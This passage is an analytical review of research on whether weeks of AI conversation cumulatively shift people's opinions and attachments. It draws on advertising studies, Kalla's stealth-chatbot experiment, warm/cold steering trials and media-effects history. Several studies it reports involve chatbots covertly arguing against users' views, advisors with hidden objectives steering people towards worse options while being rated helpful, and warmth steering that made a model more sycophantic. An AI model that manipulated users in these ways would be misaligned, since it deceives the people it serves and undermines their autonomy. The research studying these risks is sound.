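Bronnenberg and colleagues found that brand preferences are highly persistent, and that experiences from 50 years earlier still affect what people buy. These preferences account for 40% of the geographic variation in market shares. They conclude that this persistence gives established companies a lasting advantage and makes it hard for new ones to enter the market.

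So everyday exposure over many years can shape what people want for most of a lifetime, and no test lasting a few weeks would have predicted it. This is a very good example of a cumulative effect but a much weaker example of persuasion, because the exposure included more than advertising. A child who ate the same peanut butter every day for ten years knew the product from eating it, not just from commercials. Bronnenberg and colleagues list habit, learning about the product, advertising and the influence of other people as possible sources of brand preference, and their design doesn't isolate any one of them.

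This study and the work on 288 brands are easier to reconcile than they look. Years of eating, shopping and seeing what the neighbors buy can form a preference that hardly changes, and that may be a large part of why more advertising for a familiar brand can add very little to sales.

### How a conversation differs from an advertisement

A television commercial is the same every time it airs, but an assistant can bring up a new fact each time, answer the objection a user raised last week, and drop an argument that didn't persuade them. Repeated conversations can therefore probably keep adding to persuasion beyond the ten exposures at which commercials wear out. The split-cable finding that new messages work better than more of the old ones supports this.

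The supply of new material still runs out. An assistant that makes 37 checkable claims per conversation would make 370 in ten, and there are probably not 370 good reasons to nationalize the railways. In later conversations it would have to repeat earlier claims, use weaker ones or make some up. An assistant with a slant across hundreds of subjects would take longer to run out of material, but users would hear about each subject less often. The total effect on their opinion of any one subject, such as the railways, would then be large only if that opinion moved along with their opinions on the others.

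A conversation also gets far more attention than a commercial, which makes each exposure stronger. But in the saturation formula, a stronger exposure also leaves less room for later ones to have an effect. Conversation may therefore bring people to their ceiling sooner without raising it much.

Advertising results could understate the effect of hidden influence, because advertisers try to sell openly and rival brands respond. The results apply better to an AI assistant that openly argues for a view.

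Brand preferences seem to have lasted because people used the product every week. An opinion about the railways also lacks that reinforcement, since most people have no occasion to act on their view of rail ownership between elections. Everyday advice is closer to the case of supermarket brands, because people regularly use what they have chosen. Someone who changes their bank, newspaper or way of planning meals because an assistant suggested it will get used to the new choice, and may well stick with it after the assistant stops mentioning it.

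## Weeks of AI conversation and political opinions

Advertising is a poor guide to hidden influence, which Kalla tested directly in the eight-week stealth experiment.

### The eight-week stealth experiment

Kalla preregistered the experiment and randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The stealth group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against participants' views of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The control group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation openly aimed at changing their minds.

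Stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes/no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

People from the same pool moved 21 points after a single open argument, so the stealth result can't be explained by fixed opinions on that policy or by survey questions too crude to pick up a change. The 21 points are also close to the 20.3 that Chen, Kalla and Le measured for chatbots on college tuition, which suggests that the open persuader was about as effective as usual.

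The control group also accounts for the drift of extreme answers back towards the middle, which made the Hong Kong study of moral judgments harder to interpret. That drift happens with an unmodified chatbot too, so comparing the groups cancels it out.

With three equal groups and no adjustment for earlier answers, a sample of this size would give the 0.034 estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's initial answers would narrow the interval, and dropouts would widen it. On this rough calculation, the true effect could be zero or more than three times the estimate, but it could not be anywhere near 0.36.

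The comparison slightly favors the open conversation over the stealth chatbot. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade than that of a covert remark made in the first week, nearly two months earlier. But if 39% of the open conversation's effect lasted a month, in line with the earlier British experiments, it would still be about 0.14 SD, four times the stealth effect.

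One percentage point is not negligible by campaign standards. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved vote choice by 0.7 points, an effect the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Votes are harder to shift than policy views, so the stealth chatbot did not necessarily do better than an advertisement.

Kalla's figure also doesn't mean that public support would change by a point, because the chatbot pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. A commercial assistant with a single slant would argue against only some of its users. If half of its users disagreed with it and moved as much as Kalla's participants did, overall support would change by about half a point, plus any effect on those who already agreed.

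### How many people heard the arguments

The 0.034 SD is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including anyone who never brought the policy up. For those people the stealth chatbot should have been just a chatbot. In the two-step account of persuasion that Chen, Kalla and colleagues use, they never received the message, so they had nothing to accept. If their views were unaffected, then:

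*effect on people who got the arguments = average effect on everyone assigned ÷ share who got the arguments*

The same average is compatible with very different effects on the people the arguments reached:

| Share of the stealth group who got any arguments | Effect on those people (SD) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

In the top row, covert arguments reached everybody and had almost no effect. That result would count against the cumulative reading, because eight weeks of repetition would have added up to very little. The bottom row, where the arguments reached one person in ten but worked about as well as an open conversation, would mainly show that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot.

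The bottom row seems unlikely. Van Green found that 8% of American adults were asking chatbots for election information. If only that share of the stealth group had raised the policy, those people would have shifted by about 0.43 SD, more than people whose whole conversation was an argument about it. It seems more likely that the subject came up for a larger share and moved each of them a little. The entire 0.034 could also be due to chance.

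Comparing people in the stealth group who raised the policy with those who didn't would not settle the matter, because people who talk to a chatbot about economic policy probably care more about it and may be harder to persuade.

A fairer test would compare the people who raised the policy in the stealth group with those who raised it in the control group. The stealth chatbot should have behaved like the control chatbot until the policy came up, so the same kinds of people should have raised it in both groups, and the comparison would isolate the effect of the arguments.

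The average over everyone assigned is the right number for someone worried about a company quietly slanting its assistant on one policy, because people's lack of interest in discussing the policy partly protects them. But that average could mislead anyone trying to predict the effect of a slant on a subject that users raise every day.

An AI that hides its aim can still be persuasive. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues with 233 people. Participants rated four options for an everyday decision, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend, before and after consulting an AI advisor. The researchers had designed one option to be the best.

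Some advisors had a hidden objective to promote a worse option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisors helpful.

Everyone in that experiment consulted the AI about the decision itself, so all of them were fully exposed to its persuasion, and few probably had strong views about fitness trackers. Kalla's participants already had a view on the policy and encountered the arguments only when the policy happened to come up. Either difference could explain why one hidden aim worked so much better than the other. Sabour, Liu and colleagues also measured preferences within a single session, before any effect had time to fade.

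### Stretching eight weeks to a year

A supporter of the cumulative reading might treat the 0.034 SD as a rate. A year has 6.5 periods of eight weeks, so if nothing faded and every period added as much as the first, the total after a year would be 6.5 × 0.034, or about 0.22 SD. On a 0 to 100 scale with an SD of 25 points, the slant would then shift opinions by about 5.5 points in a year, compared with 0.85 points in the first eight weeks.

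That calculation assumes that a remark from January still has its full effect in December, which is very unlikely given the fading that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured. It also assumes that the user keeps raising the policy at the same rate, never tires of the arguments, never notices the slant, and hears no more from the other side than before.

The stock model from the advertising research gives an idea of how much fading alone would matter. Each row of this table starts from the same 0.034 SD after eight weeks and continues the same daily influence:

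| How the influence fades | After 1 year (SD) | After 5 years (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| No fading | 0.22 | 1.1 |
| All of it has a half-life of 22 days | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| A quarter has a half-life of a year, the rest about 13 days | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 14% never fades, the rest has a half-life of about 17 days | 0.09 | 0.35 |

With any of the three kinds of fading, the total effect after a year is less than half of 0.22. If all of it fades quickly, the eight-week trial had already measured most of the effect there would ever be. If a small part never fades, the effect would accumulate, as the cumulative reading holds, and the accumulated effect would last. But five years of stealth persuasion would do only about as much as one open conversation does in a few minutes.

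The 0.22 is an upper illustration only in that it assumes no fading or saturation. The estimate behind it, 0.034, is uncertain. Multiplying the top of its rough confidence interval by 6.5 gives about 0.8 SD, and multiplying the bottom gives a negative number. Because the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, it can't be used to calculate a reliable yearly rate.

### Four weekly conversations in Italy

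Kalla's participants may have encountered the arguments often or hardly at all. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian project from spring 2025 that fixed the number of conversations. In it, 770 adults talked with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept the same model and subject throughout. The subjects were climate change, math anxiety and health misinformation, and the models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and one from Mistral.

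Participants began each session by writing at least 50 words about the subject. The researchers then gave the model a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, and later instructions to keep replies to about 100 words and never let the person change the subject. They also gave participants ready-made prompts for challenging the AI, such as asking whether it was sure. After ten exchanges, participants rated how convinced they were of their "initial arguments", how much the conversation had changed their opinion, and how human the AI had seemed. They also said how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than give to a relevant charity.

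Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that participants' conviction hardly changed. People who started out highly convinced of their arguments seldom became much less convinced, and those who did shift usually moved only to a neighboring part of the scale. Ratings of opinion change and of how human the AI seemed changed more. Many participants said a conversation had changed their opinion a fair amount, yet remained firmly convinced of what they had argued at the start.

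Those two answers look contradictory, but one participant, whose record Carrillo and colleagues print as an example, gave both at once. This person rated how convinced they were of their initial arguments at 100 out of 100 and the change in their opinion at 50. Their written thoughts on climate change begin like an encyclopedia entry and turn into a bulleted list, so the text may well have been pasted from somewhere.

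People could give both answers without being careless. The question about change doesn't specify a direction, so someone who came away with better reasons for their old view could truthfully report a large change. Carrillo and colleagues suggest treating that rating as a measure of how influenced people felt, which seems right.

The conviction rating is also ambiguous, because by the third week "initial arguments" could mean what the person wrote that day or what they wrote in week one. A participant who had changed position in between could be fully convinced of that day's arguments, and the rating would not show the change.

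The timing of the ratings is a bigger problem for settling the dispute over accumulation. Participants first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study has no equivalent rating from before it. Flat ratings could therefore mean either that the first conversation did most of the persuading and the next three added nothing, or that no conversation had any effect.

The study also had no group without an AI, so it can't show what effect talking to any of the four chatbots had. The researchers did randomly assign people to the chatbots, so a difference between, say, DeepSeek and Claude could be a real effect of the model, provided that similar people dropped out of each group.

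Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and 770 of those (29% of registrants) passed the quality checks. People willing to argue with a chatbot about math anxiety for four weeks are probably not typical of Italian adults, even though the invitation went to a sample chosen to represent them.

The claim in the title, that AI persuades only susceptible people, rests on correlations. Trust in AI was the best predictor of how much change people reported, and a statistical model that also used traits such as personality explained about a third of the variation in those reports. But the researchers did not assign people to different levels of trust. People who trust AI may be easier to persuade, or they may just be more willing to say it influenced them. The researchers measured trust again before every session, so the later scores may partly reflect how the earlier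 conversations went.

### How each reading can answer

Kalla's experiment favors the minimal-effects reading. Tadepalli's argument, published eight days earlier, relied on elections and influence operations, where randomization was impossible. Kalla ran a randomized test under conditions closer to ordinary use and did not find the large effect seen in survey experiments. Kalla concludes that the survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

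If a low dose explains the result, proponents of the minimal-effects reading can reply that ordinary use also delivers a low dose. An assistant could bring up the policy more often, but each unprompted remark about taxes would make users more likely to notice that something was wrong.

But people sometimes invite open persuasion. The Los Angeles voter who asked Claude how to stop a candidate did so voluntarily, and such users could get a conversation much closer to the one with the 0.36 SD effect than to the one with the 0.034 SD effect.

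Supporters of the cumulative reading can also object that Kalla's control group talked to an AI for eight weeks too. If ordinary chatbots already lean one way, they influenced both groups, and comparing the groups would miss that influence. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) gives this objection some support. In spoken conversations about whether something had gone too far or not far enough, even a model with no instruction to take a side moved opinion by 0.37 points on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with a control group. Models that argued for a side moved it by 0.96 points in one direction and 0.38 in the other.

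*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found a clear persuasive effect when the researchers told models to argue for a side, and none when the models simply gave information. The confidence interval for the informational version excluded even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. An unmodified chatbot may therefore shift opinion on some questions but not others.

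Covert persuasion should have one advantage, since it gives people no cue to defend themselves. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little preparation makes people harder to persuade, and people don't prepare for an argument they don't expect. In Kalla's experiment, this advantage fell far short of making up for the lack of a sustained argument. It might matter more on a subject that people raise constantly and have never made up their minds about.

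Talk2AI provides little evidence for either reading. Conviction was stable after four conversations, as the minimal-effects reading predicts, but the first measurement is missing, so an early shift may have gone unrecorded. Participants felt influenced, which gives the cumulative reading some support, but that feeling is weak evidence of a changed opinion when conviction stays the same. Ratings of how human the AI seemed were among those that moved most, but they have more to do with attachment to a chatbot than with politics.

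## Weeks of AI conversation, attachment and personalization

Weeks of conversation with an AI might change how people think and feel about the AI, as well as their political opinions. Other trials about as long as Kalla's eight-week experiment asked, among other things, whether people enjoyed talking to the AI, would miss it or thought it was conscious. Several of those answers changed more than policy views did in Kalla's experiment.

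### A month with a warm or a cold AI

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these trials. In it, 2,028 British adults talked with an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. The researchers varied how hard the AI tried to form a relationship with the user. Warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the person, while cold versions were formal and impersonal.

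The researchers varied the warmth of the open model Llama 3.1. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted a fixed amount of that pattern while the model wrote. This gave five versions, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (warmest).

The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotional lives or British politics, and gave half of them an AI that remembered earlier conversations. About 91% of those who had a first conversation stayed to the end, so dropout is a much smaller worry than in the Italian trial.

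The main comparison is between the two warm versions and the two cold ones:

| Rating, 0 to 100 | Average lead of the warm versions (points) | What happened over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | 7.4 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not detectable) | No detectable change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | 6.0 | Rose with every version, faster with warmer ones |
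| Feeling understood by the AI | 10.3 | Fell with every version, faster with warmer ones |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 | No detectable change after the first week |

People tired slightly of the warm AI, whose engagement ratings fell by about 3 points over the month. The cold AI's ratings rose by nearly 4 points, which accounted for slightly more than half of the narrowing of the gap between them.

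By contrast, sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, so it may reflect a reaction to the ending more than a steadily growing attachment.

Kirk and colleagues interpret these trends as "wanting" diverging from "liking", as it can in gambling or heavy phone use. They sorted participants by whether their wanting and liking rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% of people, while 23% wanted the AI more but liked it less. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person wanted the AI more but liked it less. The sorting depends only on the direction of change, so someone whose liking fell by half a point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply.

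The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for health. Straight after a chat, the warm versions lifted people's mood a little more than the cold ones did, but they had no measurable effect on loneliness, anxiety or general wellbeing. People who talked about their emotions every day ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who talked about politics.

The comparison between emotional and political conversations is also the trial's best evidence of accumulation. The emotional group scored 7.2 points higher than the political group on relying on the AI in the first week, and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. Their lead in comfort with sharing personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. The same people answered every week and the researchers had assigned the topics at random, so the widening gaps are hard to explain without some accumulation.

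Most outcomes peaked at the moderately warm setting of +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 would score about +0.3 on their scale, fairly close to the peak.

It's also uncertain how much of this comes from warmth itself, because steering the model toward warmth also made it more sycophantic. At settings slightly beyond those in the trial, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at the cold end to 89% at the warm end. Some participants may have become attached because the AI agreed with them.

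### One session compared with twenty

In a second study by Kirk and colleagues, 1,506 other people had one session with the AI and answered a follow-up survey about five weeks later. After a month of daily conversations, people with a warm AI were 5.8 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future than people with a cold one. After a single session, the difference at follow-up was 1.3 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

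Beliefs about whether AI is really conscious followed the same pattern. The difference was 4.9 points after a month of conversations, but after one session it was 0.9 points, too small to detect reliably. Most people in both studies still thought AI is not conscious.

This seems to fit the cumulative reading, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study. Both samples came from the same pool, yet people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from people who sign up for a single session. That weakens direct comparisons between the studies, such as the finding that people were more willing to spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI after a month than after one session. The four differences above are less affected, because each comes from comparing warm and cold versions within a single study.

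The timing of the surveys is a more serious problem. People in the long study answered just after their last conversation, whereas people in the short study had not talked to the AI for a month. People in the long study had therefore talked to the AI more times and much more recently.

The stock model from the advertising research can show how much this matters. Suppose these attitudes fade as political opinions did in the earlier British experiments, so that about a third of an effect is left after five weeks. The table shows two opposite accounts of the companionship result, in points:

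| | Straight after one session | Five weeks after one session | Straight after the full month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every session adds to the last | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| The first session has the full effect and later ones only renew it | 5.8 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Measured | No survey | 1.3 | 5.8 |

Given the uncertainty around the 1.3, twenty small effects may have accumulated, or nothing may have accumulated and an ordinary single-session experiment would have found the entire effect. Asking the short study's participants the same questions right after their conversation would have made it much easier to tell which account is correct.

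### Daily ChatGPT conversations and the choice of a confidant

A month of assigned conversations can also change whom people want to confide in. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk about personal matters, non-personal matters, or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

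| Assigned conversations | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

People in the personal group confided in ChatGPT because the researchers told them to, and their preferences shifted even though they hadn't chosen to do it themselves. The non-personal group had the same daily task and hardly changed, so time spent with an AI can't explain the shift by itself.

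The cause of the rise in choosing an AI is less clear. In the personal group, 43% of conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with about 10% in the group that could discuss anything, yet the rise was nearly as large in the second group. A few emotional conversations may be enough to produce it, or people may come to trust an AI that helps them with whatever they ask.

The three groups also differed before the first conversation. The personal group started 11 points ahead of the non-personal group in willingness to choose an AI, a gap that chance would very rarely produce if the groups were about the same size. Dropout may have caused the gap, because Shi and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analyzed only the 981 who had completed nearly everything. They adjust for people's first answers, but that doesn't remove other differences between those who stuck with daily personal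 conversations and those who stuck with non-personal ones.

Participants answered the preference question only at the start and the end, so the trial can't show whether the shift grew over 28 days or happened in the first two days. The trial also used an older version of ChatGPT than the paper's date suggests, since another paper on the same trial came out in 2025.

Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments with five-minute conversations. Participants said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The assignment affected this choice even among people who had first asked for a human.

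The title of the paper attributes this to AI support, which shifts preferences "even when it is not" chosen. But the starting points suggest that a brief conversation with a person moved preferences more than one with an AI did. Of the people who talked to the AI, 67.7% had already wanted an AI, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Of those who talked to a human, 62.2% had wanted an AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Most of the gap therefore came from the group that talked to a human. People in that group found their partner less judgmental than they had expected, which may be part of the reason.

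### Five days of relationship advice

Google DeepMind ran a shorter trial in which 992 people asked an AI for advice about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The first group's AI kept no information between sessions, the second group's AI received summaries of earlier conversations, and the third group's AI had a profile based on a long questionnaire about the participant's life. *Tailored to you* reports that people in all three groups felt closer to the AI as the days passed and rated it more competent and useful. Neither kind of personalization detectably changed how fast these ratings rose.

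Repetition therefore mattered more than personalization, but the evidence for repetition is weaker. The researchers assigned the type of AI at random, so the comparison between types is a proper experiment. But everyone had five sessions, and no group went without a chatbot. Part of the rise could come from people getting used to the questions, or from people who disliked the AI dropping out. Nearly 10% of those who completed the first session did not complete all five.

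The same caution applies to participants' views on what is acceptable. After five days they were more willing to say that people may share intimate information with a chatbot or look to one for friendship. They also became less comfortable asking other people for advice, except in the questionnaire group. *Tailored to you* suggests this group may have differed because an AI working from survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend. The five-day trial did not test that idea directly.

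### Whether knowing the user makes an AI more persuasive

Repetition and personalization often go together, but they are separate influences. An AI can talk to someone a hundred times and remember nothing, or use a detailed profile to write that person a single message. Personalized political messaging was notorious before chatbots existed. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes how Cambridge Analytica took data from 50 million Facebook users to target advertisements in 2016.

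The largest test, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found a small benefit from personalization. It compared three methods. The simplest gave the AI the participant's starting opinion and their written reasons for it. The other two also used nine facts such as age, gender and party, one to train the model and the other to pick the most promising of its draft replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

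Even an AI that starts with no information about a person can adapt during a conversation by answering the person's objections. This could explain why advance knowledge adds so little in a chat, but it doesn't explain the results for written messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two American experiments with 3,681 people, in which GPT-4 argued against participants' views on immigration or schooling. Some people read a general argument, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to what they had said about themselves. The tailored arguments were no more persuasive. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 2 points or more, so they could easily have missed a benefit of half a point.

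Other researchers have found larger benefits from personalization. Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT to match advertisements, political appeals and health messages to people's personality or ideology. According to the summary in *Tailored to you*, people found the matched messages more persuasive, and the matching affected how much they were willing to pay or donate. Someone may rate a message as persuasive without changing their opinion, so the ratings are weaker evidence than the willingness to pay.

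Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had people debate either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and party. Without those facts, the researchers could not detect a difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 and human debaters. That points to a benefit from personalization, but the benefit could still be small, because GPT-4 may have been slightly more persuasive than people even without the facts. The experiments that found small benefits compared the personalized and general versions directly.

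*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the evidence on targeted messages as mixed. Whether targeting works may depend on what the AI is trying to change. For example, personality could help predict which phone advertisement someone will like but be a poor guide to which argument about immigration will convince them.

Kirk and colleagues tested memory over a much longer period. Participants noticed when the AI had memory. On a 0 to 100 scale of whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, those with the remembering version gave it an average of 84, and the others gave it 33. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the AI, or on their health. It made the AI seem slightly more like a friend, by 3.0 points, and AI in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. People can also mistake an AI's friendliness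 for knowledge of them. Among participants whose AI had no memory, those with a warm version thought it remembered more than those with a cold version did.

The five-day trial also found that memory did not make people feel closer to the AI or accept more impossible suggestions from it. The rate at which people revealed personal details did rise faster with the memory version, though the researchers had not planned that analysis. After the first session, both personalized groups were less inclined to take the AI's advice than the group without personalization. The memory version had no earlier sessions to draw on that day, but it had the same instructions to personalize as the questionnaire version, so something in those instructions, rather than knowledge of the user, probably caused this reluctance.

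Short tests can't show whether an AI gets better at persuading someone as it learns about them. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, notes that personalization might work much better over months or years. The two longer trials don't settle the question either, because their published results cover closeness, reliance and wellbeing but not how much memory helps an AI change someone's opinion.

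In the British experiments, personalization made a conversation about 5% more persuasive. If every conversation with an assistant were 5% more persuasive, the total effect after a year would also be at most about 5% larger, however many conversations there were. Personalization would matter a great deal only if its benefit grew as the assistant's record of the user got longer.

An assistant that remembers its users might also have more influence because people use it more, even if each conversation is no more persuasive. Participants in all these experiments were paid to turn up, so personalization had little chance to affect how often they talked to the AI.

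### Why feelings about AI moved when policy views barely did

The gap between this result and Kalla's is smaller than it looks from the raw numbers. Kirk and colleagues compare warm versions with cold ones, which push people in opposite directions, while Kalla compares a slanted chatbot with an ordinary one. If answers about future companionship have an SD of about 25 points, the 5.8-point difference is 0.23 SD. The effect might be roughly half that when measured against an ordinary model, which lies between the warm and cold versions. That is still about three times Kalla's 0.034 SD, though it falls near the top of the rough interval around that estimate.

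One explanation for the remaining difference is that people have weaker views about AI. Most adults have heard arguments about taxes for years, but few have thought much about whether software can feel pain. This fits how quickly participants in Kirk's trial decided whether their AI was more of a friend or a tool. But weak prior views can't be the whole explanation, because people in Kalla's open conversation also changed their minds about economic policy. And although people have a lifetime of experience confiding in other humans, the share of the personal group in the ChatGPT trial who would choose a human still fell by 10 points.

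Exposure was also far more constant in Kirk's trial than in Kalla's. Kirk's participants spent roughly two or three hours with a warm or cold AI, and almost every sentence it wrote carried the assigned style, while Kalla's chatbot argued only when the policy came up. This probably explains a good part of the difference in results. The amount of exposure can't explain all of it, however, because the non-personal group in the ChatGPT trial also talked to an AI every day for four weeks and did not become more inclined to confide in it.

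That group's result makes more sense if the subject of the question matters. A person who talks to an AI about a quarrel with their sister learns what that is like and can decide whether to do it again, while a person who asks for help with a spreadsheet learns nothing about how the AI handles a quarrel. A remark about tariffs gives neither of them any experience of tariffs, only a claim they can believe or ignore. Preferences about AI may therefore form through use, as preferences for a brand of coffee do, and a month of use could change them without any persuasion.

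Beliefs about consciousness fit this explanation less well. The warm versions claimed to have feelings, so participants were hearing an assertion as well as having an experience. But the AI was making that assertion about itself, and someone who has talked to it twenty times may feel entitled to judge whether it is true.

If this explanation is right, the results support the cumulative reading for what people want from AI but don't settle whether it also holds for their politics. Kirk and colleagues collected data that could help answer that question. Every week, participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Those results, which the researchers planned to publish separately, would show whether people who grow attached to a warm AI also become more willing to follow it on subjects other than the AI itself.

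Attachment could affect political influence by increasing the time people spend with an assistant. People in Kirk's trial who were sadder to see the conversations end also wanted more AI companionship in future. If they act on that wish, they will be exposed more often to any slant the assistant has.

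## What media-effects research found about short and long exposure

Media researchers were studying how years with a slanted source affect political opinions long before chatbots existed. Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, date the academic debate to the decade after the First World War, when Harold Lasswell studied the propaganda of the warring countries. Since then, researchers have studied exposures ranging from a single campaign advertisement to decades of television. The long exposures are especially useful here because no AI trial has lasted nearly as long.

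### How researchers came to expect small effects

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how a presidential campaign changes people's minds. They interviewed the same group of about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, about once a month from May to November. They reported in *The People's Choice* (1944) that most minds didn't change. About half of the group had picked a side by May and kept to it, and only about 8% switched parties.

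Voters mostly read and listened to the side they already supported. Those who changed their minds were more likely to credit a conversation than a newspaper or the radio. Lazarsfeld and his colleagues concluded that the media reach many people indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who follow the news and talk about it with friends and family. According to Badouard, this work led to the view that people bring their opinions into line with those around them because they want to belong to their group.

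The minimal-effects view began with a study of long exposure, the Erie County panel, whose members lived through six months of campaigning. But everyone in the county was exposed to both parties' campaigns, so researchers couldn't tell from the interviews whether the campaigns had no effect or had opposite effects of about the same size.

Joseph Klapper reviewed this and later research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960). He concluded that the media usually reinforce the views people already have and seldom change them on their own. But he thought the media could be quite effective on new issues, where people have no view to defend. That fits the month-long trials, in which people's views about AI itself moved readily.

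In a 1959 article on why experiments and surveys disagree, the psychologist Carl Hovland noted that a third to a half of the audience, or more, often changed their opinion in an experiment, whereas surveys such as the one in Erie County found that a few percent did. He thought most of the gap came from differences in how researchers ran the two kinds of study.

An experimenter shows everyone the message, while a real broadcast reaches mostly people who already agree with it. Experimenters usually measure opinion soon afterwards, but a survey may come weeks later. Experimenters also tend to pick subjects on which a single message might plausibly change someone's mind, while surveys tend to ask about things people care about deeply, such as their vote. Tadepalli makes a very similar argument about forced exposure.

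### Television as a lifelong influence

George Gerbner, who studied television at the University of Pennsylvania, expected years of viewing to give people a shared picture of the world more than to change their votes. He thought this was television's most important effect, and that researchers missed it by looking for changes of opinion. By the 1970s many Americans had watched similar stories for hours a day since childhood, so researchers had no views from before the exposure to compare with.

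George Gerbner's cultivation theory predicts that heavy viewers will describe the world as it looks on television. For example, television shows far more violent crime than most people encounter, so heavy viewers should overestimate their chances of becoming victims.

On average, heavy viewers give slightly more of the answers the theory predicts. In 2021 Erik Hermann, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan pooled 406 samples from five decades and found an average correlation of 0.107. With equal numbers of heavy and light viewers, the two groups' average answers would differ by about 0.2 standard deviations.

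But people decide for themselves how much television to watch. Someone who lives in a dangerous neighborhood may stay in at night, watch a lot of television and have good reason to fear crime.

Paul Hirsch (1980) reanalyzed national survey data that Gerbner's group had used. When he adjusted for several background characteristics at once, very little of the relationship remained. He also divided the respondents more finely. People who never watched television were often more fearful than light viewers, and people who watched eight hours a day or more were often less fearful than ordinary heavy viewers. If fear builds up with exposure, it should have risen steadily from one group to the next.

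Gerbner's group replied that television pulls different kinds of people towards a common outlook, which they called mainstreaming. Television could therefore make some groups more fearful and others less so, with little change in the average. That is possible, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, because an increase, a decrease and no change can each count as support.

Later research kept finding correlations near 0.1, but mostly by comparing heavy and light viewers in the same way, so it had the same weakness. Cultivation research therefore gives the cumulative reading only weak support. Gerbner's point about the missing "before" also applies to AI trials, because many people who join one today have already used chatbots for years.

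### Messages that cancel out

The political scientist John Zaller offered another explanation for the small effects in surveys. In his 1996 chapter "The Myth of Massive Media Impact Revived", he argued that the media change many opinions, but that the changes cancel out when people get about as many messages from one side as from the other. For example, a voter who follows a presidential race closely hears from both campaigns every day.

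Zaller looked at contests in which one side's message was much louder, such as congressional races between a well-known incumbent and a challenger with little money. He expected the largest shifts among people who pay a moderate amount of attention, because they notice the loud campaign but miss the quiet one. The most attentive people hear both, and the least attentive hear neither.

If Zaller is right, a stable opinion can be the result of two strong influences, and it would move if one of them stopped.

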